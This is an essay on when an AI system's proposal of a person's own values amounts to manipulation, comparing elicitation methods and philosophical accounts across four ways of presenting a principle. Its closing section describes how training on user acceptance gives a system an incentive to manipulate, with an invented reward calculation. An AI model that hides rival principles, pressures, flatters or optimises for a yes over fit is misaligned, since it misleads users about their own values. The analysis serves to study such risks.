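# When an AI's Proposal of a Person's Own Values Counts as Manipulation

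## How a system turns a person's judgments into a proposed principle

Value elicitation means finding out what people care about and putting it into words that others can use. Researchers have long done this with surveys and interviews. More recently, they have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of the work. The model reads a person's opinions, choices or conversations and writes down a value or rule that seems to underlie them. It then presents this to the person as what they value and asks them to confirm it.

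Such a proposal can help, because people often know what they think about a particular case without being able to say why, and the system may put the reason into words better than they could. But the same procedure could also give someone a new view and present it as one they already held. An observer who sees only the proposal and the person's agreement can't tell which happened. To judge whether the system manipulated the person, the observer also has to look at how the system arrived at the principle and presented it, and why the person agreed.

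### Six judgments and three principles

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot what she thinks of six deceptions. She finds three all right: praising a friend's dull speech, keeping a grandson's arrest from his dying grandmother, and telling a burglar that nobody else is home. She finds the other three wrong: telling a buyer that a car with bad brakes is sound, hiding the loss of joint savings from a partner, and padding a CV. Each of her verdicts on a particular situation is a case judgment.

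From the six case judgments the system derives a proposed principle, a general statement that it offers her as a value or rule she already holds. At least three would do:

- A: Deception is wrong when it does more harm than good.
- B: Deception is wrong when the deceiver does it for their own gain.
- C: Deception is wrong when it withholds facts that someone has a claim to for a decision of their own.

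| Case | Her judgment | On A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull speech | All right | Pleases the friend and costs nobody anything | For the friend's sake | The speech is over, so he has nothing to decide |
| Grandson's arrest | All right | Spares her distress in her last days | For the grandmother's sake | No decision of hers turns on it |
| Burglar | All right | Protects the household | For the others in the house | He has a decision to make but no claim to the facts |
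| Bad brakes | Wrong | Puts the buyer in danger | Gets the seller a better price | The buyer is deciding whether to buy |
| Lost savings | Wrong | The partner makes plans with money that is gone | Spares the deceiver the blame | The partner has a claim to know what there is to plan with |
| Padded CV | Wrong | A better candidate loses the job | Gets the deceiver the job | The employer is deciding whom to hire |

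On the natural reading of the cases, all three principles get all six right, though single cells are open to dispute (a grandmother who could still change her will does have a decision to make). A principle's fit is the share of a person's case judgments that it reproduces. A, B and C all have perfect fit, which makes them rivals, and they express different ideas. A is about consequences, B is about motives, and C is about what one person owes another.

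The system shows her only A. She thinks of the grandmother and the car, finds that A works for both, and says yes. She has no way of knowing that there were alternatives, however arbitrary the choice of A was.

### From judgments to a yes

The process has seven steps, though few systems take all of them.

1. The system collects case judgments. It can ask for verdicts directly, have the person choose between pairs of options, interview them, or go through old conversations. The choice of cases already limits the outcome: six questions about deception will not produce a principle about loyalty.
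2. It generates candidate principles, usually by asking a language model what might explain the judgments.
3. It selects among the candidates, by fit or by some other rule.
4. It words the winner. Someone might accept "does more harm than good" and balk at "the ends justify the means", although a system could write either to cover the same judgments.
5. It presents the result, alone or next to rivals, as a guess or as a finding.
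6. It asks for endorsement, which is the person's acceptance of the proposed principle as their own.
7. Someone uses the result, for instance to steer a personal assistant or to train a model that millions of other people will talk to.

A person may first agree to let a system infer and propose their values. They consent to this process before seeing any principles, so their consent can't substitute for endorsement, which means agreeing to a particular sentence.

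Moral philosophers use a similar method on their own judgments. John Rawls described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and its end state is called reflective equilibrium. As Brophy (2025) explains in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, a person starts from her considered judgments, meaning those she did not make in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest. She looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise either one, and she goes back and forth until the whole set coheres. In an example Brophy takes from Rawls, the principle that whatever the majority wants is just may look plausible, but it conflicts with the firm judgment that a majority may not take away someone's freedom of conscience, so the principle has to change. The philosopher Norman Daniels later distinguished a narrow version of the method, which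 covers only judgments and principles, from a wide one that also includes background theories, such as what psychology has found out about unreliable intuitions. Critics point out that the method can lead to several different, equally coherent sets of beliefs. Brophy grants this but replies that people can still compare the results, as scientists compare theories.

A system that proposes principles changes reflective equilibrium in two ways. In reflective equilibrium, the person searches for principles herself, so she sees the candidates she rejects. She can also revise either her judgments or the principle. The woman in the example could read A, think of a padded CV that harmed nobody, and decide that padding a CV is not always wrong. Or she could keep her judgment and reject A. A system that treats her six judgments as fixed data and asks her only to approve A gives her no opportunity to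 revise those judgments and little opportunity to reject A.

### Two working designs

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, automated the early steps. The name plays on Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse method starts from judgments and works back to the list. Its raw material is pairwise choices: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The goal is the constitution c, of at most n principles, that maximises

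agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

where p_o stands for the person's original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. It is a measure of fit, then, but of fit as one particular model reads the principles.

The algorithm first has a language model look at each choice separately and propose principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It then groups principles that are close in meaning and keeps one from each group at random. Next, the model applies every remaining principle to every pair of answers and records a vote for one answer, for the other, or for "not relevant". The algorithm discards principles that do not help to reproduce the choices or that apply to too few pairs (by default, fewer than 10%). It then ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the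 top n. On the six deceptions, A, B and C would each get six correct votes and no incorrect ones, so they would tie.

When Findeis and colleagues generated 30 choices from three arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs, the method often produced constitutions close to the original preferences. They also used it to write "personal constitutions" of three principles each for two users of Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare chatbots' answers. One user had made 9 choices and the other 12. Each constitution helped the model reproduce its own user's choices but did not work well for the other's. This shows that the differences between the constitutions reflect differences between the users. It is weaker evidence that either constitution is right, because there were too few choices to hold some back for a test. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain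 the same data equally well, and that they cannot claim any of them reconstructs a person's true reasoning. Their software displays a warning to that effect with every constitution it generates. The algorithm also has no step for asking the person who made the choices to endorse the result.

That step is central to Moral Graph Elicitation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and had a chatbot built on GPT-4 interview them. Participants picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

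If someone answers with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the interviewer asks what they pay attention to when making such choices, what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It also tries to separate values from practical criteria. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the quietness reflects something they cherish. Another prompt then turns the answers into a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of the things the person attends to. The person can ask for changes until they are satisfied. In the study, 97% of participants ended up with a card and 89.1% felt well represented, but the second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy if they would also have accepted a card that did not fit.

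The system sometimes showed a person a card from an earlier participant's interview instead of the one it had written from their own. To merge duplicates, it first searched the earlier participants' cards, and a language model judged whether one of them expressed the same value. If so, the person saw the existing card and was asked how well it captured what they cared about. When asked later about these substitutions, 95% said that the card represented them well. So a participant could endorse, as their own value, a text written from a stranger's interview. This is harmless if the model was right that the two values are the same.

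In one published transcript, a Christian participant began by saying that the girl should not have the abortion. Several questions later, the chatbot presented a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users, and asked whether she was satisfied. She said no. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the card changed. The chatbot's reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the project's purpose, which was to combine everybody's cards into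 one target for training models.

To combine the cards, the system showed participants short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and asked whether that person had become wiser. The majority's answers linked the cards into a "moral graph" of 85 values. GPT-4 wrote the stories, under instructions to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, and say it is not yet known how far a convincing story can sway people.

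### What researchers have built since

Moral Graph Elicitation has since become part of a larger programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents it as early work on "thick models of value", which are meant to record the considerations behind a choice instead of slogans. Other groups have changed individual steps of the method.

The system in *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) collects its material without asking people about their values. Twenty people chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot whose instructions told it to behave like a good friend and did not mention values. A model then drew a map of what each person had talked about and predicted their answers to a standard values questionnaire. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate, and 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet when they compared two unlabelled charts of their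 values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's predictions, 15 preferred their own. The map and the chart are different things, so these results are not directly comparable, and the sample was small and young. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an agent uses the appearance of understanding to mislead people.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) moves further away from asking people directly. Its protocol combines role-playing games, participants' records of their own lives and researchers' field notes, and a language model acting as an anthropologist turns them into a moral profile. Using several sources is meant to avoid relying on the participant's self-awareness alone, but presumably it also makes the profile harder for the participant to dispute.

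The generating step can misread people because a choice does not show why they made it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and two chatbot answers both politely ask what this means. An annotator preferred the longer answer, writing that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. A model that saw only the choice might conclude that this person values detail. Bell and colleagues therefore use people's written reasons as well as their choices.

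*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that changes the presenting step and comes closest to reflective equilibrium. The system collects a person's verdicts on an AI agent's behaviour, suggests which features the person may be going by, and adds others they could consider. The person explains why each feature does or does not matter, and judges the cases again if their view has changed. Two studies, with 30 participants in total, tested the system on respectful behaviour in a simulated orchard and on dilemmas for driverless cars. The dialogue made the system's predictions of people's verdicts 9 to 12% more accurate than those of a version without it. But participants gave the test verdicts after the dialogue, so the gain does not show whether the dialogue uncovered their views or helped to form them. The studies also allowed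 only one round of revision, to save time.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Findeis, applied constitutions from the 2024 method in different ways. When one language model read the whole list of principles and decided, its verdicts matched a simple majority vote among those principles only 73% of the time. Different models applying the same principle to the same pair of answers also agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. A refined version of the method, which rewrites vague principles using counterexamples, raised the match with the majority vote to 78%. The woman who says yes to A has approved a sentence about harm and good, but what a system then does in her name depends on what the model reading that sentence counts as harm.

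## What counts as manipulation, account by account

Whether the system manipulated her into saying yes depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have not settled on a definition. Most place it between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) separates two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, when it is wrong, why.

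Influence can be manipulative without being wrong. Suppose an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's feelings until she reveals where she has hidden a bomb. This looks both manipulative and justified. Anyone who defined manipulation as "wrongful influence" would have to decide whether the interrogator did wrong before they could say whether he manipulated her. The philosopher Allen Wood prefers to define manipulation by facts about the situation, because those facts can then serve as reasons for condemning or approving it. Similarly, an observer can establish that a chatbot misled a user about her values before deciding whether it wronged her.

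On the evaluation question, a common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation. Stronger considerations can outweigh it, as with the bomb, and in some settings, such as a feint in sport, it does not apply at all. Philosophers disagree about its basis. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, argues that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, also appeal to autonomy, whereas *Autonomy and online manipulation* defends the view that someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous. Noggle describes a case that is awkward for the autonomy view, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but begins to waver, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Sophie Gibert denies that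 manipulation is wrong in itself and thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The accounts below mainly answer the identification question.

### Four ways to propose the same principle

The woman's six judgments fitted A (more harm than good), B (the deceiver's own gain) and C (facts that someone has a claim to) equally well. To see what each definition of manipulation implies, keep A fixed and change the way the chatbot proposes it:

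- In the open version, it shows her A, B and C, explains that all three fit her judgments, and asks which of them she holds, if any.
- In the silent version, it shows her A and asks whether this is her principle. It does not mention that others fit.
- In the consistency version, it adds that she would contradict her own six judgments if she rejected A. This is false, since she could hold B or C.
- In the praise version, it adds that she has thought about honesty with rare care, and that A is what someone as compassionate as her would believe.

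Suppose too that a human interviewer writes the chatbot's messages. He knows that B and C fit, and he wants a yes to A because it is the easiest to program. The example needs a human because many definitions of manipulation require an intention, and whether software can have intentions is a separate question. Michael Klenk's definition, by contrast, requires only carelessness about whether an influence reveals reasons.

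She also sees only A in the consistency and praise versions, so any objection to the silent version applies to them too. The verdicts below on those two versions concern only the sentence the chatbot adds.

### Bypassing reason

Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means the influence works without any deliberation by the person. An imaginary subliminal advert would do this if it flashed the words "Drink Coke" too fast to notice and viewers then went and bought one, though real subliminal adverts almost certainly have no such power. Ordinary manipulators rarely work this way. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. His plan depends on their reasoning, because they have to notice the quotations, infer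 that he is like them, and see this as a reason to vote for him.

In all four versions, the woman reads A, tests it against the cases of the grandmother and the car, and answers. She reasons each time, so none of the four is manipulation on the literal definition. The same will hold for most proposals of a principle, because asking people whether a sentence expresses their values invites them to think about it.

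Gorin also tests weaker definitions, which allow that a manipulator may engage someone's reason while subverting it. One requires the manipulator to put the person in a state in which they cannot think properly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. This definition does not cover a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment and tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it, when she would have accepted if told that 90% survive. He does not put her in such a state, but only exploits a bias she already has.

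On a broader definition, which covers the doctor, manipulators keep a person's reason from serving her ends as defined by her present beliefs and values. Gorin gives a counterexample in which a man stands to inherit from his cousin, who is convinced that life would not be worth living without God. The man gives him the best arguments for atheism, hoping he will kill himself, and the cousin does. The cousin reasoned well given what he valued, so the definition doesn't count this as manipulation. The definition is also of little use for proposed principles, because applying it requires knowing the woman's present values, which the conversation is supposed to establish.

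A looser definition could count any non-rational influence as manipulation. The praise would then be manipulative, but so would dressing up for a job interview, as Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Covert influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

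The political theorist Robert Goodin gives the example of the United States renaming its War Department the Department of Defense. People who adopted the new name also accepted that someone was threatening the country, and they might never have asked whether this was true. Similarly, in the silent version, the question "Is this your principle?" leads the woman to assume that the chatbot found one principle behind her judgments, when it found three. On the covert account, this is the clearest case of manipulation among the four, provided she could not easily have found out about the other two principles. A button next to A that showed them might change the verdict.

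The usual objection is that people can sometimes tell they are being manipulated. *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a 2012 draft by Barnhill, describes a father who wants his daughter to cancel a trip to Brazil and save her money. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may know exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty and cancel.

Susser and his co-authors reply that open influence of this kind is either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest other defences of the account. A manipulator may intend to hide the influence and fail, or a person may know in the abstract that a website is trying to influence her but forget this while absorbed in it. But they point out that people complain about obviously manipulative adverts, which would make no sense if manipulation were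 hidden by definition. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That view still excludes a teenager who nags for a new phone, since everybody in the house knows what the teenager wants.

In the consistency version, the woman notices the push but doesn't realize that the claim behind it is false. She can see the praise too, though she may not notice how it affects her judgment of A.

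### Trickery

Noggle (1996) defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Werner (2024) sets out these ideals in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*: beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should follow the person's beliefs about what there is reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most. Attention can also be faulty, as when someone dwells on a minor point and overlooks a major one. Claudia Mills gave a related definition in 1995, that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who makes Othello believe falsehoods about his wife and feel a jealousy that she has done nothing to deserve.

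Barnhill thinks Noggle was nearly right, and she uses pairs of cases to show how much his account explains. In one pair, a father manipulates his daughter by making her feel guilty when he himself thinks guilt is uncalled for. If she had embezzled money and he made her feel guilty about that, he would not be manipulating her. In another, someone who bakes cookies before showing a house to buyers manipulates them, because a nice smell is a poor reason to buy a house. A baker who puts warm cookies in an open window does not manipulate anyone, because the smell is a good reason to buy cookies.

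She then narrows the account by excluding plain lies and intimidation, which she regards as different kinds of influence. She also requires that the person fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically against the person's self-interest, or likely to be against it in the circumstances. She draws the self-interest condition from a series of invented cases about George W. Bush. When an adviser tells him that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, the adviser stokes an excessive self-interest, but Barnhill considers this just advice. When the vice president tells him that he is the kind of man who makes the tough decisions, and he approves torture to live up to it, she calls it manipulation. Like the vice president's remark, the praise version gives the woman a flattering description of herself and makes accepting A part of living up to it.

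Her pride may not be a faulty emotion, though, since some pride is warranted if she did think carefully about the six cases. If the compliment keeps her from asking whether A is right, the fault is more likely in her attention.

The consistency version is easier to classify. It gives her a false belief and a bad argument, so it is manipulation on Noggle's definition and on Mills's, although Barnhill might class it as a simple lie. How to classify the silent version largely depends on what the interviewer wants her to think. If he hopes she will conclude that only A fits, he is trying to induce a false belief without stating it. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) describes a gentler form, in which someone argues for a view he considers true and justified but deliberately leaves out true information because he fears it would mislead the listener into rejecting the view.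 That would describe an interviewer who sincerely believed that A was her principle and kept quiet about B and C to avoid confusing her, but the interviewer in the example picked A for convenience.

Trickery accounts don't easily cover emotional blackmail and nagging. A man who threatens to sulk unless his friend cancels her plans may give her no false belief, since she correctly expects him to sulk if she keeps them.

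### Pressure and weakness

The pressure account works best on such cases. In a 1986 book on informed consent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced he needs it and could refuse, but that would be awkward, so he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this kind of influence, which falls between convincing and forcing, as manipulation.

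The pressure account fails as a full definition because Iago manipulates Othello by tricking him, without needing to pressure him. Most defenders of the account say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Even this may claim too much. In another of Barnhill's cases, two shoppers grab the same coat at a clearance sale, and one glares and says "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" until the other gives in. Barnhill thinks this is intimidation rather than manipulation, because the stranger simply overpowers the other shopper's will.

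The consistency version is the clearest case of pressure among the four. The woman feels self-consistency pressure, the push to accept a principle because rejecting it would seem to contradict what she has already said. The silent version puts hardly any pressure on her, beyond the slight awkwardness of telling a polite questioner that he has misunderstood her. The praise version puts some pressure on her if she feels that rejecting A would mean rejecting the compliment.

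Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition says that a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness of theirs, so it covers both trickery and pressure. In his main example, Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife sets out to seduce him so that he will stay at home. He accuses her of manipulating him, and she admits it. Neither deceives the other, and arguing with him would probably not have worked. Barnhill adds that manipulative flattery works through weaknesses such as vanity, gullibility and perhaps insecurity, which makes the praise version a natural candidate for manipulation.

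But some manipulators exploit traits that are not usually weaknesses. In a case that Barnhill adapts from Goodin, a member of Congress overwhelms her listeners with acronyms and obscure programmes, then shows them a chart with one red line pointing down and says that the bill will wreck the economy. People overwhelmed by detail are grateful for anything that makes sense of it. That habit usually serves them well, and it becomes a weakness only because of what the speaker has done. Barnhill calls this a contextual weakness and adds it to the definition.

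Someone who has just judged six cases and wants to know what they have in common is in a milder version of the same position when a chatbot offers her one neat sentence as the answer. The wish to be consistent normally makes people reason better, but it too can become a contextual weakness, because it can mislead people who see only one way to be consistent.

Rudinow's definition handles more cases than trickery or pressure alone, but it does not explain what the two halves have in common.

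### Reasons

Gorin locates the fault in how the manipulator chooses a means of influence. In his later account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The manipulator uses whatever works best, which is sometimes a good reason.

In the clearest case, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments, all of it true, to win her trust. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he still manipulated her, even though she had good reasons for her beliefs and held them for those reasons. Mills's definition does not cover this case because the man never presented a bad reason as a good one.

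The silent version is manipulation on this account, because the interviewer chose A for being easy to program and would have shown her B if B had been easier. The praise is manipulation even if she deserves it, since he would have given it even if she didn't. The open version can be manipulative too, if the interviewer is frank about A, B and C only so that she will trust him when he proposes something worse. But the account may be too broad. A tutor who teaches correct proofs purely for the fee, and would teach incorrect ones for the same fee, does not seem to be manipulating the pupils.

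Massimo Renzo's 2025 account still ties manipulation to reasons, but focuses on what happens to the person manipulated. He argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. They rely on her ability to deliberate and turn it against her. This explains well why Othello's case is so disturbing, since he concludes for himself that his wife is guilty, from evidence that Iago has arranged. But the man who gives sound advice is a problem for Renzo, because the listener responds to her reasons just as she should.

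On Renzo's account, the silent version is manipulation if the interviewer leaves out B and C to keep her from weighing them, but not if it never occurred to him that she might want to see them. The praise is manipulation if he wants her to accept A because of the compliment. This holds even if A really is her principle, because she would still be accepting it for the wrong reason.

Noggle's question of which reasons count applies to both accounts. A person may have reason to do something in her own judgment, or because of facts she doesn't know. Her moral reasons may also conflict with her interests.

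### Mistakes, and doubts about any definition

In *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, Noggle (2026) defends a single theory, from his 2025 book, that covers both trickery and pressure. On this theory, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment), as when a pressured parent buys a phone despite thinking it is a bad idea.

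The weak point is the claim that pressure always works through akrasia. A woman who gives in to a friend's threat to end the friendship may have concluded, correctly, that the friendship matters more to her than what he is asking for. She has made no mistake, yet he seems to have manipulated her.

Under the theory, the interviewer can succeed in two ways in the consistency version. She may believe the false claim, or she may doubt it but say yes against her better judgment to end the conversation. The silent version is harder to assess because it depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she would have picked A from the full list, hiding the list did not cause her to choose the wrong principle, though it may still have left her mistakenly believing that there was no list.

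In *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) thinks that all attempts to define manipulation have failed. He treats it as a cluster concept, which has typical features but none that every case must have. These features include getting into someone's head, exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, hiding what one is doing, affecting them in ways they don't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine holds the cluster together. On this account, cases lie on a scale, with no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence. Noggle and Cohen comment on each other's theories in a special issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*.

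This view has the advantage that no single counterexample can refute it. Felicia Ackerman defended a similar one in 1995, and Barnhill jokes that she will fall back on it once people have raised enough counterexamples to her own definition. But the view also implies that manipulation is very common. Cohen includes the small tricks people use to calm each other's insecurities in conversation, and he concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he also denies that it always shows disrespect. Most people use the word as a criticism, so he may be describing something broader than what they mean.

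On Cohen's scale, the open version is near the harmless end. The silent version is further along, because it hides the fact that there were three answers, and people who ask what their judgments have in common would expect to be told that. The consistency version is further along still. Where the praise falls depends on how insincere it is and how much she needs to hear it.

### The verdicts compared

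| Account | Open | Silent | Consistency claim | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Covert influence | No | Yes, if she could not easily find out about B and C | Partly: she sees the push but not that the claim is false | Only if she does not notice its effect |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if he wants her to think that nothing else fits | Yes, or else a plain lie | Yes, if it distracts her from whether A is right |
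| Pressure | No | No | Yes | Slightly, if refusing A feels like refusing the compliment |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | No | Only if it deceives her | Yes | Yes, if it works through vanity |
| Failing to track reasons | No, unless the frankness is a ploy | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if it is true |
| Turning her agency against her reasons | No | Yes, if he wants to keep her from weighing B and C | Yes | Yes, if he wants a yes for the wrong reason |
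| Induced mistake | No | Only if it causes her to make one | Yes, if she believes it or gives in against her judgment | Only if it causes her to misjudge A |
| No sharp definition | Hardly | To some degree | To a high degree | To some degree |

On almost every account, the open version is not manipulation and the consistency version is. The accounts differ most on the silent version, because they make the verdict depend on different facts. On the covert account, it depends on what she could have found out, which an observer can check by looking at the screen she saw. On the trickery and mistake accounts, it depends on what she came to believe, and someone would have to ask her. For Gorin and Renzo, it depends on the interviewer's reasons, which might be in his notes or might not be recorded at all. Two observers could therefore agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether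 it was manipulation.

In a later paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests handling such disputes in applied ethics by identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. In the silent version, the feature is that the interviewer knew of two other principles and did not mention them. People can discuss whether that was acceptable without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

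### Why values are a hard case

On the trickery and mistake accounts, something has to be wrong with the state the manipulator induces. When a seller convinces a buyer that a car's brakes work, the buyer can check that belief by testing the brakes, but it is much less clear what anyone could test when an interviewer gets a woman to value what A says.

Part of the proposal, "This is the principle behind your judgments", is a factual claim about her. If it is false and she believes it, she has a faulty belief. But her six judgments can't show that it is false, since they fit A perfectly. She might also adopt A because she likes it now, without caring which principle she held before. Then the fault would have to lie in the value itself, and judging that requires a standard. Werner distinguishes three possible standards: the influencer's, the recipient's and an objective one.

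In 1996, Noggle defined manipulation by the influencer's own standards, by analogy with lying. Just as a liar says what he himself believes to be false, a manipulator leads people away from what he himself considers ideal for them. An interviewer who sincerely believes everyone should hold A therefore does not manipulate the woman by flattering her into holding it, provided he also thinks her pride and her reasons are as they should be. Noggle accepted a similar result for a racist who incites fears he thinks are justified.

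Werner finds such results implausible, and he illustrates the problem with an invented man, Egon, who believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever suits Egon. However Egon treats people, he never leads them away from what he considers ideal, so on this account he could never manipulate anyone. The interviewer in the example raises a different difficulty because he has no opinion about which principle she ought to hold, so he has no ideal that A could fall short of.

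Another option is to use the woman's own standard, which Noggle rejected because influencers often don't know other people's ideals and so couldn't tell whether they were manipulating anyone. There is a further problem when the influence is on her values, because her standard can change along with them. Before she accepts A, she might think it wrong to deceive a partner about a decision of theirs even when no harm comes of it. Once she has accepted A, she may think this is fine. Something has then gone wrong by her old standard but not by her new one.

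That leaves an objective standard. Applying it requires knowing whether A is the correct view of deception, which moral philosophers have argued about for centuries. Noggle doubted that an objective standard existed even for emotions.

The objective standard is also easy to abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Skwire's complaint about George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, two economists who wrote a book on manipulative marketing. She thought they were too quick to see manipulation when shoppers, often poorer than the two economists, bought things the economists considered foolish. Someone who dislikes A could likewise assume that anyone who accepts it has been manipulated.

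Barnhill's self-interest condition does not settle the matter either. Choosing a house for its smell is against a buyer's interest, but it is hard to say whether a person is better off believing A or C.

A more promising approach is to look for faults in the woman's other states of mind rather than in the value itself. She may have believed that nothing else fitted her judgments, or thought that consistency left her no choice, or been distracted from the question by the compliment. Each of these would be a fault whether or not A is true. But suppose she had no false beliefs, felt no pride or pressure, and knew that other principles might fit. She accepted A because it was the one on the screen, and would have accepted B just as readily. Her state of mind is hard to fault, yet the interviewer's choice decided which value she left with.

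## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

The interviewer in the example knew about B and C and chose A anyway. In most deployed systems, software picks the principle, words it and displays it, perhaps without anyone at the company ever reading it. If manipulation requires someone who intends something, then the woman is not manipulated when software replaces the interviewer, even though she sees the same sentence and gives the same answer.

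### Training on acceptance

A system can come to choose principles badly without anyone wanting it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this could happen. A language model can pick up manipulative habits from the human writing it imitates. A system can also learn to manipulate because developers optimise it for human feedback, such as approval, clicks or watch time, and manipulation gets more of it. The paper's example is a recommender that draws people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put so much time into it.

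For a system that proposes values, the obvious feedback is the user's yes. Suppose the developers give it a reward of 1 whenever a user accepts a principle and 0 whenever a user declines. Take only users who gave the same six judgments as the woman, and two candidates. One is C (facts that someone has a claim to). The other is new:

- D: Deception is wrong unless it is a kindness to the person deceived.

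D gets five of the six cases right. It fails on the burglar, because she thinks it is all right to tell him that nobody else is home, even though this does him no kindness. But D is short and warm, while C reads like a contract. Suppose 80% of these users say yes to D and 55% to C.

| Principle | Fit | Acceptance (invented) | Rank by fit | Rank by acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 of 6 | 55% | 1 | 2 |
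| D | 5 of 6 | 80% | 2 | 1 |

If the system shows D with probability p and C otherwise, its average reward is 0.55 + 0.25p and the average fit is 1 − p/6. Training pushes p towards 1, where the reward is highest and the fit is lowest. This happens because the reward doesn't include fit, not because anyone told the system to prefer principles that fit badly. The developers could add fit to the reward with weight w, so that C scores 0.55 + w and D scores 0.80 + 5w/6, but C would score higher only if w were above 1.5.

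The numbers are made up, but *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which models learn to produce answers that score well on a reward model (a stand-in for people's preferences) without satisfying the people.

The two rankings would agree if people reliably rejected principles that didn't fit their judgments. D's popularity may also carry information, since some users may read D, think again about the burglar, and decide that they were wrong about him. But a yes earns 1 whether the user reconsidered the case or just found the sentence pleasant, so the system cannot learn to tell the two apart.

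Carroll and colleagues distinguish an incentive from an intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Here the choice of principle affects what the user believes about herself and therefore how she answers, and her answer sets the reward. A system may not act on an incentive, for instance because it has had too little training. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

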